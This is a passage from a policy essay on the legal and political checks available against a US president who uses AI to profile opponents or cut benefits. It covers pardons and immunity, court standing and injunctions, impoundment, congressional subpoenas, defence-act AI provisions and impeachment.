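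Victims could try to sue the officials. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established, which is hard to show for a new use of AI. The Supreme Court has also made it very difficult to sue federal officials for constitutional violations. Congress could let people claim damages when the government uses AI to violate their rights, an option raised in the Lawfare essay. This could help, because a presidential pardon can't cancel a damages award, but victims would first have to find out what had happened.

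### State prosecutors

Presidential pardons don't cover state crimes, so state prosecutors could charge an official whom the president had pardoned. But federal officers are immune from state charges if federal law authorised what they did and they reasonably thought it necessary. They can also ask to move the case to federal court, where a federal judge would decide whether they are immune.

Trump's New York case shows how long this can take. In May 2024 a jury convicted him of 34 felony counts of falsifying business records to hide a payment to the adult film actress Stormy Daniels. He received no punishment. His lawyers say that prosecutors used evidence of official acts, including testimony about Oval Office conversations.

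Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused three times to move Trump's hush money case to federal court. ABC Audio's *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 an appeals court found he had wrongly believed a case could never move after conviction and had misjudged whether Trump had good cause to ask again. The court also asked for a pause in the separate state appeal. International Business Times UK's *Trump Gets Fresh Chance To Overturn Stormy Daniels Hush Money Conviction* (2026) explains that the conviction stands for now and that the court didn't decide whether the evidence violated the immunity ruling.

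### When an AI agent carries out the order

Criminal law punishes people, so the prospect of prison can't deter an AI agent that profiles a president's opponents. Someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a federal crime is generally as guilty as if he had committed it himself. But if the president instructs the agent directly, as an official act, he is the person most clearly responsible and may be immune from prosecution.

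Engineers would still have to maintain the agent, and someone would have to give it access to the data. Prosecutors would usually need to prove that these people knew what the agent was for, and an engineer who maintains a general-purpose system may not know. A programme that once needed a hundred analysts, any of whom might have refused for fear of prosecution, could therefore put only two or three people at legal risk, and a president could pardon them all.

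AI logs would be better evidence than most human witnesses can provide. Prosecutors might be able to show exactly what a subordinate typed. But a former president's lawyers would probably argue that his exchanges with an AI adviser can't be used as evidence because they are private records of an official act, and no court has decided that question.

Lawfare also asks when requiring a human to approve an AI system's actions would ensure that someone is accountable. Such a rule would be most useful if a named official had to approve and sign for any use of AI to investigate Americans, because that official would have a personal reason to ask whether the order was legal. It would be much less useful if one person could approve thousands of actions at once.

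### The fired inspectors general

Prosecutors also need someone to discover the crime. Inspectors general can read an agency's files and question its staff, and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE had misused location data. By law, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general.

On 24 January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general without notice, in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Eight sued, including those for the defence, health and state departments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* (2025) reports that in September Judge Ana Reyes said it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. She still refused to reinstate them, because he could have given notice and fired them again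 30 days later.

Reyes put off the remaining questions until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. That decision has probably weakened the plaintiffs' position. America First Legal, a conservative group, had argued in the case that presidents may fire inspectors general at will, because they would otherwise answer to nobody. But the notice rule lets a president fire inspectors general as long as he first explains why to Congress, so a court could uphold it even after *Slaughter*.

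A stronger law might resemble the one at issue in *Abramowitz v. Lake* (Pillard, 2026). A federal appeals court kept the director of Voice of America, the state-funded broadcaster, in his job because the law barred the government from firing him without an advisory board's approval. A similar rule for inspectors general at the big departments would be harder to defend because the president appoints them.

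The inspector general offices still exist and have the same legal powers. By May 2025 Trump had nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies whose inspectors general sued, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, at the Labor Department. Presidents have always chosen inspectors general, and a partisan background doesn't prove that someone will ignore wrongdoing. But every new inspector general knows that Trump fired their predecessors illegally and that a judge did not reverse the firings.

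### Did the threat of prosecution ever restrain presidents?

Roberts's main argument is that presidents who feared prison would be too cautious, and that each new administration might prosecute the last one. This is a serious concern. If advisers tell a president that an AI system is attacking the power grid, he may have to approve a response within minutes, on uncertain legal advice, and a hostile successor could later call almost any mistake a conspiracy. But the argument is much weaker for the invented cases, because a country loses nothing if its presidents hesitate before forging evidence or profiling their opponents.

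No president had faced criminal charges before 2023, which could suggest that prosecution was never a working check. Roberts thought this history left the question of immunity open. Sotomayor argued that presidents had assumed they could be prosecuted. Gerald Ford pardoned Nixon in 1974, and Nixon accepted, which would have made little sense if he were already immune. That assumption didn't stop Nixon, and nobody can measure how much it restrained other presidents.

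Removal from office and electoral defeat probably matter more to most presidents than prosecution, because they take away power directly. Prosecution has to wait until a president leaves office, and the prospect of it can give one who has committed serious crimes a reason to stay. The threat of punishment is more useful against the officials whose help he needs, because they can't be sure he will still be in office to pardon them. An official who expects a fair election and a change of party has good reason to refuse an illegal order.

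## Courts as a check on the executive

A judge can stop a president who is still in office, while prosecutors have to wait until he leaves. To do so, the judge needs a plaintiff with standing to sue, a government act that courts may review, a remedy that would prevent the harm, and officials who obey the order. Secrecy and automation can make each of these requirements harder to meet.

### What a challenger has to prove

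A plaintiff has standing if the defendant has injured her or is about to, and a ruling could help. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 surveillance of foreigners abroad. They often spoke to people the government was likely to be watching, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the plaintiffs had no standing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a series of guesses. The government would have to target one of their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contact's messages, and capture the plaintiffs' own words in those messages. The plaintiffs' spending on travel to avoid surveillance didn't count, because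 otherwise people could give themselves standing by spending money on a precaution. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that interception was very likely, given what the government wanted to know and could already do.

Only the government knew whom it was watching, so the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could hardly meet Alito's test without a leak. A few months later, Edward Snowden leaked an order from the phone records programme. It covered a company that served the American Civil Liberties Union, which therefore had standing in the case it won in 2015. A politician whom an AI model was secretly profiling would face the same obstacle as the *Clapper* plaintiffs.

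Even an asylum seeker with standing to sue would need a specific government action to challenge. Most lawsuits against federal policies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people contest an agency's "final" action. An agency could change its policy without any obvious final action by adjusting an AI model, for instance so that it rates asylum seekers from one country as less credible. The government might argue that the model only gives advice and that each applicant should challenge her own rejection, though she might never learn that the model had changed.

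In June 2025, the Supreme Court also narrowed the remedy courts can offer. It ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which protect everyone affected by a policy and not only the people who sued. Justice Barrett wrote that such orders were "conspicuously nonexistent" for most of US history, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's historic year of Supreme Court victories*. The ruling has a sensible purpose, because one judge could previously block a policy nationwide even after the government had won in several other courts.

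Since *CASA*, judges have issued broad orders in class actions and in lawsuits by states. The case arose from Trump's attempt to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States, and within two weeks of the ruling a judge in New Hampshire blocked the policy again for a nationwide class of children. But the members of a class must share a legal question. If an AI system gave every person a different reason for losing a benefit, the government could argue that they had to sue one by one, and their lawyers would answer that the same model had made all the decisions.

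### The ruling against Trump's tariffs

The strongest recent evidence that courts can stop a president is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 on 20 February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over illicit drugs and the trade deficit, then used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from nearly every trading partner.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but Chief Justice Roberts held that regulating something doesn't normally include taxing it. The government couldn't name any statute in which it did. The Act also lists eight other things a president may do, such as blocking or prohibiting imports, and none of them raises revenue.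 Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented, arguing that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating trade.

Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so this part of the opinion isn't binding. An AI company could still cite it if a president claimed sweeping new power over AI models under an old statute.

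Two of the justices who voted against the tariffs, Gorsuch and Barrett, were Trump's own appointees, and he ended the tariffs by executive order. But the case was slow. Trump announced the worldwide tariffs on 2 April 2025, and lower courts had ruled against them by the end of May. Those courts paused their rulings during the appeals, so importers kept paying. In June the Supreme Court refused to speed up its decision on whether to take the case, and it didn't agree to hear the case until September, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog. *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (Howe, 2026) reports that importers had paid an estimated $200 billion or more, and that the justices didn't say whether or how the government should refund it.

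### How often the administration loses

In February 2026 the New York Times was tracking more than 600 civil lawsuits against the administration. Courts had at least partly halted its policies in over 150 of them, and had let policies stay in effect in over 350 while the cases continued. Of the 128 finished cases, challengers had won 49, the administration had won five, and two had mixed results. Courts had dismissed the other 72, which can happen for reasons unrelated to a policy's legality, such as lack of standing.

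Goldsmith cites these figures in Executive Functions' *The Federal Court Snapback* and concludes that the courts are checking the president forcefully. He points to Supreme Court orders that stopped the government from deporting people under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 without any legal process, kept a Federal Reserve governor in her job while her case continued, and left in place a block on sending the National Guard to Chicago.

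The administration does much better on appeal. The ABA Journal's *Trump’s appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* reports that the newspaper also analysed more than 500 orders from 2025. The Axios summary *Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (2026) reports that district courts, where cases start, ruled for Trump's policies 25 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for appeals courts and 88 per cent for the Supreme Court.

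Higher courts still leave many of the administration's early defeats in place. Education Week (2025) counted 36 education cases in which challengers won at first, and eight in which a higher court blocked a ruling against the administration. But among the national security cases in Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker*, the Supreme Court had paused or thrown out lower-court orders 19 times and upheld two.

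The 88 per cent figure exaggerates the Supreme Court's support for Trump, because the government mostly brings cases it expects to win. Goldsmith argues that the administration doesn't take dozens of other defeats to the Court because it knows the justices would rule against it. But the Court's emergency orders, which decide whether a policy can continue during a lawsuit, can settle a matter in practice. If an agency may fire its staff while the case goes on, most of them will have found other jobs before a court decides whether the firings were legal.

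### Deference, and what better paperwork would change

Judges defer to presidents most on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it accepted the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic's model. Lawfare counts 24 national security cases that ended in the government's favour and 16 that the government lost. The 24 include dismissals, so we can't conclude from them that the government does better in national security cases than in others.

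Judges presume that officials have acted properly and given their real reasons. This presumption of regularity can spare the government from handing over documents. It has weakened since 2025. Judge Paul Friedman wrote that the president "may have forfeited the right" to it, and Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) lists 90 cases in which judges distrusted what the government told them.

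The same study lists 91 cases in which judges found a decision "arbitrary and capricious", often because an agency had ended grants with form letters or given no evidence. AI could prevent many of those defeats. A model could write a separate, plausible explanation for each of 10,000 cancelled grants, along with a file of supporting evidence. Challengers would then have to prove that the explanations were a pretext. A more careful president would therefore probably lose less often than this administration has. Better explanations and evidence wouldn't have saved the tariffs, however, because Trump had no legal power to impose them.

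### Counting disobedience

The Associated Press found that district judges ruled the administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits during its first 15 months. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which a court had blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full terms of other recent presidents. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (2026).

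Just Security counts 34 such cases up to March 2026, plus at least 740 petitions by individual immigration detainees up to June. It includes a case only if a court expressly found non-compliance, so it omits a dispute over legal aid for migrant children in which the judge demanded progress reports but never ruled that officials had disobeyed her. But the 34 cases vary greatly in seriousness, and include both public comments by Justice Department staff about a murder defendant and the Agriculture Department's failure to follow orders on food aid.

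The government disputes that these failures amount to defiance. In February 2026, a judge in Minnesota fined a government lawyer $500 for each day that officials kept a released immigrant's identity documents. The lawyer told the judge, "It's a capacity issue" (Cole and Sneed, 2026, *Minnesota judge holds federal attorney in civil contempt*). She answered that the government had caused its own staff shortage. A lack of staff can't explain another case, in which a senior Justice Department official insisted that a ruling against holding immigrants without bond wasn't binding, and the administration went on denying bond hearings around the country.

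Courts have difficulty punishing officials who disobey their orders. Judge James Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt after it flew more than 100 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador despite his order. The government argued that his written order didn't cover people who had already left US airspace. Despite a dissent, two D.C. Circuit judges, both Trump appointees, ended his inquiry in April 2026 because it would probe high-level national security discussions, according to The New Republic's *Two Trump Judges Block Criminal Contempt Inquiry Into Trump Officials*. A president can also pardon criminal contempt, and the marshals who enforce court orders work for the Justice Department.

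Civil contempt, which uses fines or detention to make someone comply, is more promising because a pardon probably can't end it. Judges of both parties have used it. In September 2026, a Trump appointee held the administration in contempt over a deportation (Lotz, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*).

### A benefit cut-off that takes one night

Suppose the Social Security Administration uses an AI system to review all 7.4 million people who receive Supplemental Security Income, a monthly payment for poor people who are old or disabled. If each file takes a minute and the agency runs 10,000 copies at once, the review takes about 12 hours. The system marks 400,000 people as ineligible and stops their payments, which average roughly $700 a month.

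| Time | What happens | What the courts can do |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | The system reviews every file and stops 400,000 payments | Nothing, because nobody has sued |
| Days 1–10 | People notice that their money hasn't arrived | Lawyers find plaintiffs and file a class action |
| Days 10–14 | The agency says it is stopping fraud | A judge issues a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts up to 14 days and can be extended |
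| Weeks 3–6 | The agency restores payments, or claims it needs more time | The judge holds a hearing and issues a longer injunction |
| Months 2–12 | Payments continue, unless a higher court pauses the injunction | Appeals courts, and perhaps the Supreme Court, review the case |

The challengers would have a strong case, because the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the government must offer people a hearing before it ends welfare payments they depend on. But many of the 400,000 could miss a rent payment in the two weeks before the first court order.

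Courts sometimes act within a day. Lawyers for Venezuelans facing deportation sued in the early hours of 15 March 2025, and Judge James Boasberg ordered a halt to the deportations that same day, according to Just Security. Planes carrying Venezuelan deportees still reached El Salvador, and the men spent four months in prison there.

Judges were more successful that spring against a partly automated policy. Immigration officials had run about 1.3 million foreign students' names through a crime database and cancelled thousands of student records based on the matches. More than 100 lawsuits and 50 restraining orders followed, and the government restored the records in late April. The students could sue quickly because universities told them what had happened.

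Officials can restore a student's record in minutes, repay a tariff with interest and send a pensioner her missing payments. But if she was evicted in the meantime, they can't give her back her flat, and the federal government's immunity often prevents people from claiming damages for such losses. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people, wrongly, of unemployment fraud. The state didn't agree to a $20 million settlement until 2022, and by then some of the victims had gone bankrupt.

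Other harms are even harder to reverse. If officials use tax records to train a model, a judge can order them to delete the files but can't easily tell what the model has retained or who has copied it. A judge also can't undo the effect of a week of illegal government propaganda on an election that has already happened.

### Experts, AI tools and automatic compliance

Federal judges can appoint their own technical experts, though they rarely do. In the benefits case, an expert could run the model on files with known answers, so the judge wouldn't have to rely on an official's sworn description of it. Congress could make the use of experts more common by paying for a small technical staff within the judiciary. In classified cases, those experts would still need security clearances, which the executive could refuse.

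The Lawfare essay discusses which AI tools could help judges keep up with an AI-enabled executive. Software could sort hundreds of detainees' petitions by urgency, or find contradictions between what an agency has told different courts. Judges would have to check the output. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings containing errors that staff had introduced by using AI. A tool could save a judge days of reading, but she would still have to give both sides time to respond.

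The essay also discusses whether designers could make the government's own AI comply with court orders automatically. This would work well for a simple order, such as one to restart 400,000 benefit payments. The system could restart them overnight, and the agency couldn't blame a shortage of staff for a delay. But many disputes are about what an order means. In 2025 officials interpreted an injunction protecting "gender-affirming care" as covering only four listed services, a reading that Judge Lauren King called "manifestly unreasonable". An AI system that followed those officials' interpretation would have misapplied the injunction in the same way.

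A compulsory delay would do more good. Congress could require an agency to give 30 days' notice before an automated system stops payments to a large group, and to start with a small sample. If the system were right about all 400,000 people, waiting a month would cost about $280 million, which is a reasonable amount to spend to find out whether it is wrong about half of them.

### Public orders and hidden ones

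Courts are strongest when a president acts openly against people who can prove what he did to them. For example, law firms and media organisations that the administration had excluded from federal property could show a judge the order. By February 2026, challengers had won four of the ten such lawsuits in the New York Times tracker and obtained injunctions in two more. Courts are therefore a substantial obstacle to autocratisation, which usually needs years of public orders, firings and funding cuts.

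Courts offer far less protection against secret profiling, where nobody can prove an injury, or against a seizure of power that takes only days. Judges also can't open an investigation on their own suspicion. They have to wait for a plaintiff with evidence, and if that evidence is inside a classified AI programme, getting it out may take a leak or a congressional subpoena.

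## Congress's control of money, investigations and impeachment

A congressional committee can start an investigation whenever its chair wants one, whereas judges have to wait for a plaintiff. Congress can also refuse to fund a programme, ban it, or remove the president who ordered it. These powers require very different numbers of votes.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and take over in January 2027. They will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). Three House races were still undecided in early December, one awaiting a recount in Minnesota and two awaiting runoffs in Louisiana (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). The table assumes that every member votes and no Democrat breaks with the party.

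| Action | Votes required | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pass a spending bill | A majority in either chamber | None |
| Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Control of a committee | None |
| Impeach a president | A House majority | None |
| Send the president a bill banning a use of AI | A House majority and usually 60 senators | 4 senators |
| Override his veto | 290 House members and 67 senators | 28 to 31 House members and 11 senators |
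| Convict him after impeachment | 67 senators | 11 senators |

Trump vowed on election night to veto Democratic bills, the Associated Press reported, so the new majority can't take away powers he already has without Republican help. It can still deny him new money and expose what he does.

### Refusing to pay

The Constitution bars the government from spending money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and officials who knowingly spend such money commit a crime. A president who wants something expensive therefore needs Congress to vote for the money.

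The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. At $2 an hour each, that would rent about 2.6 million H100-equivalents for a year, more than any lab was using at the end of 2025. With that much compute of its own, the executive would depend far less on the labs and their cloud companies. The administration planned to get the money through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Analysts expect that plan to fail when the new Congress convenes, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

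Money that an earlier Congress has already provided is much harder to withhold. In July 2025 Republicans gave ICE about $75 billion to spend by September 2029. Taking it back would require a law, which Trump could veto. ICE could therefore run a system for complete visa enforcement for years without a new appropriation.

Presidents also move money from one purpose to another. In 2019 Congress gave Trump much less than he wanted for a border wall, so he declared an emergency and took $3.6 billion from military construction. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. During the 2025 government shutdown, the Pentagon paid troops with about $8 billion meant for research. Few members wanted to object to paying soldiers, so the president could set this precedent with little political risk.

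A shutdown is also a crude way to stop a misuse of AI. It halts food inspections and sends home the staff of inspectors general. The White House also has considerable influence over which work counts as essential, and an agency that had prepaid for compute could keep its AI agents running after most of its staff stopped work.

### When misuse is cheap

Budgets limit presidents partly because hiring people is expensive. By the earlier estimate, reading all of the country's private text would take about 20 million people. At $100,000 each, they would cost $2 trillion a year, which no president could hide from Congress. A small AI model could do the reading for about $120 million, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Pentagon's $1.1 trillion base budget request, and officials could pay for it under an existing contract. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their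 models for $1.

Cutting an agency's budget won't stop a use of AI this cheap unless the cut is deep enough to stop the agency's useful work too. Congress would have to ban the use itself. It often imposes such bans through a clause in a spending law that forbids agencies to spend any of the funds on a stated purpose.

In 2003 Congress used such a clause against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for terrorists. The ban ended the project, but Congress allowed some of its tools to continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that parts of the research had moved to the NSA. A ban on using money from any law for AI that sorts Americans by political opinion would be much harder to evade than a ban on a named programme, which an agency can easily get around by changing the programme's name.

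Officials may also ignore a ban. In 2014 the Obama administration moved five prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay in exchange for a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found that the Pentagon had illegally spent $988,400 on the transfer. Nobody was prosecuted. The Justice Department decides whether to bring such cases, so criminal penalties for breaking a spending ban do little to restrain officials whom the president wants to protect.

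### Letting the money expire

A president can also weaken oversight through impoundment, which means refusing to spend money that Congress has approved. For example, if Congress gave $50 million to an expert board that tested classified AI systems, like the one Deeks proposes, a president who disliked the board could try to withhold the money.

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars on programmes he opposed. Under the Act, a president may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and hold the money for up to 45 days in which Congress is in session. If Congress doesn't agree, the president must release it. The process can work as intended, as it did in July 2025, when Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting.

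In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The fiscal year ended on 30 September, before the 45 days were up, so the money would expire even if Congress did nothing. The administration argued that the Act allows a request at any time and that presidents had long declined to spend money they thought wasteful. GAO considers the tactic illegal because it lets a president cancel spending without a vote.

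A federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court paused his order for about $4 billion of it, over three dissents. The majority thought the Act probably prevented aid groups from suing as they had, but didn't decide whether Trump had acted lawfully. The money expired four days later.

GAO also found in 2025 that agencies had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, the Head Start preschool programme and medical research. The Act lets GAO's head sue to get funds released, but the office has hardly ever done so. It sued in 1975 and dropped the case after the government released the money. A president could object that an official who works for Congress can't enforce the law. Congress could better protect the imagined board by giving it money that doesn't expire and letting the board itself sue.

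### What committees can demand

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. If officials were using AI to profile opponents, investigators would want the contracts, the instructions given to the model, its logs, and testimony from the engineers who maintained it. The intelligence committees could start an investigation with less evidence, because the law requires the president to keep them informed of intelligence activities, though he can limit the first notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders. Members who receive classified briefings usually can't tell the public what they learned, and a committee can't ask about a system that officials have hidden from it.

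When an official refuses a subpoena, Congress can refer him for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to charge him. In 2012 the department declined to prosecute Eric Holder, Obama's attorney general, after the House held him in contempt. The House can also sue, as it did after subpoenaing Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. In theory either chamber could have its own officers arrest a witness, but neither has done so since the 1930s. The House's quickest response would be to withhold money the official's department wants until he complies. The Senate could also refuse to confirm the president's nominees.

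Congress can often get information more easily from AI companies than from officials. A lab can't claim executive privilege on its own behalf, and it may want to explain what the government asked for. Trump made this harder on 20 November 2026 with Executive Order 14438. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* explains that the order requires contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work or communications with the executive, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. An agency can end the contract of a company that disobeys, or bar it from future contracts.

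The administration said it wanted to protect confidentiality and reduce duplicated legal work. These are ordinary concerns, since presidents need some private advice. But the order sets no deadline for the White House to respond, which could delay an investigation for months. Lawyers quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* also ask whether the order covers discussions about matters such as export licences. A committee investigating why Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos and Fable would want to know what was said in those discussions.

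Executive Order 14438 leaves Congress's subpoena power in place and covers communications, not every business record, so a committee could still demand the number of Americans a system had profiled. But a company that refused would probably face little risk of prosecution while Trump's Justice Department decided whether to bring charges. It could lose its contracts if it defied the White House. OpenAI, Google and xAI all have agreements with the Pentagon, so many companies would probably wait for instructions from the White House.

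### The inquiry into impeachment threats

On 7 November, four days after the election, Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate what CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) called impeachment threats. He accused Democrats of extortion for threatening officials with impeachment and Republican donors with prison. *Trump orders DOJ to investigate Democrats over "lawfare" threats* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he cited no statute and offered no evidence of extortion.

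One of Trump's targets was Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had said in October that she wanted the prospect of legal trouble to deter young people from working for his administration. Republicans said she was threatening people for their political views. Slotkin said that accountability should depend on whether someone had broken the law. The Justice Department had investigated her before, over a video in which she and other Democrats told service members that they could refuse illegal orders. A grand jury refused to indict them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump orders DOJ to look into Democrats for 'threatening' people*.

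The attorney general, Todd Blanche, announced no investigation the next day and wouldn't name a crime (Silverman, in *Blanche Responds to Trump's Call to Investigate Democrats Over 'Lawfare'*). On 9 November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned Representative Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, that investigations meant only to frighten people might be criminal. Blanche then said his department would keep working with Congress, according to ABC News' *White House confronts Democrats over planned probes, claiming possible 'criminality'* (2026).

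Aaron Reitz, a federal prosecutor in Texas, went further by sending half a dozen letters that told Democrats to preserve records and suggested their plans might violate people's constitutional rights. He called this the start of a "preliminary" inquiry, according to the Associated Press' *Warning letters to Democrats thrust Texas prosecutor into spotlight*. The public record shows no charges.

Prosecutors would have great difficulty bringing any such charges. The Constitution's speech or debate clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for legislative acts, which include issuing subpoenas and holding hearings. Truthout's *Trump's DOJ Is Already Working to Undermine Congressional Oversight* describes a more realistic use of Reitz's argument, which is to fight the subpoenas themselves. Reitz cites *Watkins v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress can't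 investigate people merely to punish them. But in the same opinion the Court said Congress can look for corruption and waste in federal departments, and in 2020 it again called the power to investigate broad.

An investigation into government use of AI could easily meet that standard, because Congress is already considering laws on the subject. Reitz's letters may still frighten witnesses, who have less protection than members of Congress. An engineer deciding whether to speak to a committee might worry about attracting a prosecutor's attention even if there is no case against them.

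### AI rules in defence acts

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so members attach many other measures to it. The acts contain some rules on AI, but few of those rules restrict how a president can use it.

| Subject | Provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Notify Congress within 30 days of changing the Pentagon's policy | Law, from the 2024 act |
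| Autonomous weapons | Report each year on lethal systems approved or deployed, until 2029 | Law, from the 2025 act |
| Suppliers | Keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek off Pentagon systems | Law, from the 2026 act |
| Autonomous weapons | Let people supervise and stop them, and record how they choose targets | Senate committee draft for 2027 |
| Nuclear weapons | Never let AI decide to launch or detonate one | Senate committee draft for 2027 |
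| Domestic surveillance | Protections less specific than in other Democratic bills | Senate committee draft for 2027 |
| Chip exports | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China | Proposed addition for 2027 |

The Senate committee's draft would do the most to preserve human resistance, since someone who can stop a weapon can also refuse to let it fire on civilians. Its records of targeting decisions would help investigators afterwards. But Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft also encourages the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as much as possible. The administration had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test them. The draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from existing Pentagon policy that has never been clearly defined.

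No enacted law would prevent another designation like Anthropic's. The first of the two laws that Hegseth used against the company began as part of a defence authorisation act. Congress could resolve the dispute in the D.C. Circuit by amending the 2018 law to require hostile intent.

The 2027 act may not pass before the current Congress ends. The House approved its version 216–212 in July, but the Senate's 50–46 vote on advancing its own fell short of the 60 needed. Jack Reed, whose bill supplied much of the AI language, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could bring the language back, though Trump could veto the act.

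### The record of impeachment

Impeachment avoids several obstacles that prosecutors face. The House doesn't have to prove an ordinary crime, presidential immunity doesn't apply, and senators may consider the president's motives.

No president has ever lost office this way. The table gives the vote on the charge that came closest to conviction.

| President | Impeached | Senate vote, guilty to not guilty | Votes short of conviction |
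|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Johnson | 1868 | 35–19 | 1 |
| Bill Clinton | 1998 | 50–50 | 17 |
| Donald Trump | 2019 | 48–52 | 19 |
| Donald Trump | 2021 | 57–43 | 10 |

Nixon resigned in 1974 before the full House could vote on impeachment, after leading Republicans told him he had lost their support. The threat of removal can therefore work, but only when the president's own party supports it.

Seven Republicans voted to convict Trump in 2021, the most senators ever to vote to convict a president of their own party. More Republicans may have thought him guilty, because some said the Senate couldn't try a president who had already left office. Four of the seven had left the Senate by January 2025, and another, Susan Collins, lost her seat in November. To remove Trump now, 11 of the 44 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

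Impeachment is also slow compared with a seizure of power that takes days. The House impeached Trump a week after the attack on the Capitol in 2021, but the Senate didn't vote on whether to convict him until a month later. A president who already controlled an obedient automated force might ignore a conviction, so Congress would have to act before he gained that control.

### Does party loyalty disable Congress?

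PBS News' *Trump's Justice Department faces a new era of scrutiny* (2026) describes a department that went almost two years without any check from the Republican Congress while it investigated Trump's enemies. Individual Republicans had reason to be careful, since Thomas Massie, one of the few who regularly opposed Trump, lost his primary to a challenger Trump supported. When Massie tried to impeach Hegseth after the midterms, the House voted 211–204 to send the resolution to a committee, effectively killing it, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Eye Trump's Crypto Fortune and Pentagon Deals*.

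The parties have cooperated more on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both wanted chip restrictions in the defence act. The restrictions would limit a power that Trump has used to loosen exports. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Trump administration had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. More than two dozen members from both parties formed a caucus that will investigate serious AI failures. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted AI rules that two Democrats had written.

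Most of this cooperation concerns China, weapons and accidents. A Republican can support chip restrictions without accusing Trump of abusing his power, but voting to stop him from profiling his opponents would imply that accusation. The refusal to renew Section 702 is better evidence that members of both parties will restrict domestic surveillance, though Congress only had to let that power expire. Congress could give any new presidential power over AI an expiry date, so that a president would need a majority to keep it instead of Congress needing two-thirds to remove it over a veto.

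Party loyalty therefore makes removing a president nearly impossible and is a serious obstacle to new limits, but it can't stop investigations once the other party controls a chamber. Committee chairs can still weaken those investigations. Some incoming Democratic chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, according to Lau et al. Without such a panel, the military, intelligence and commerce committees would each see only part of how a president was using AI.

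Republicans might support limits that begin with the next president. Neither party knows who will win in 2028, so a law that took effect in January 2029 would let Republicans restrict a possible Democratic president without voting against Trump. Trump would have two years without those limits, but Congress may have to accept that delay to get 11 Republican senators to vote to override a veto.

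## State governments as a counterweight

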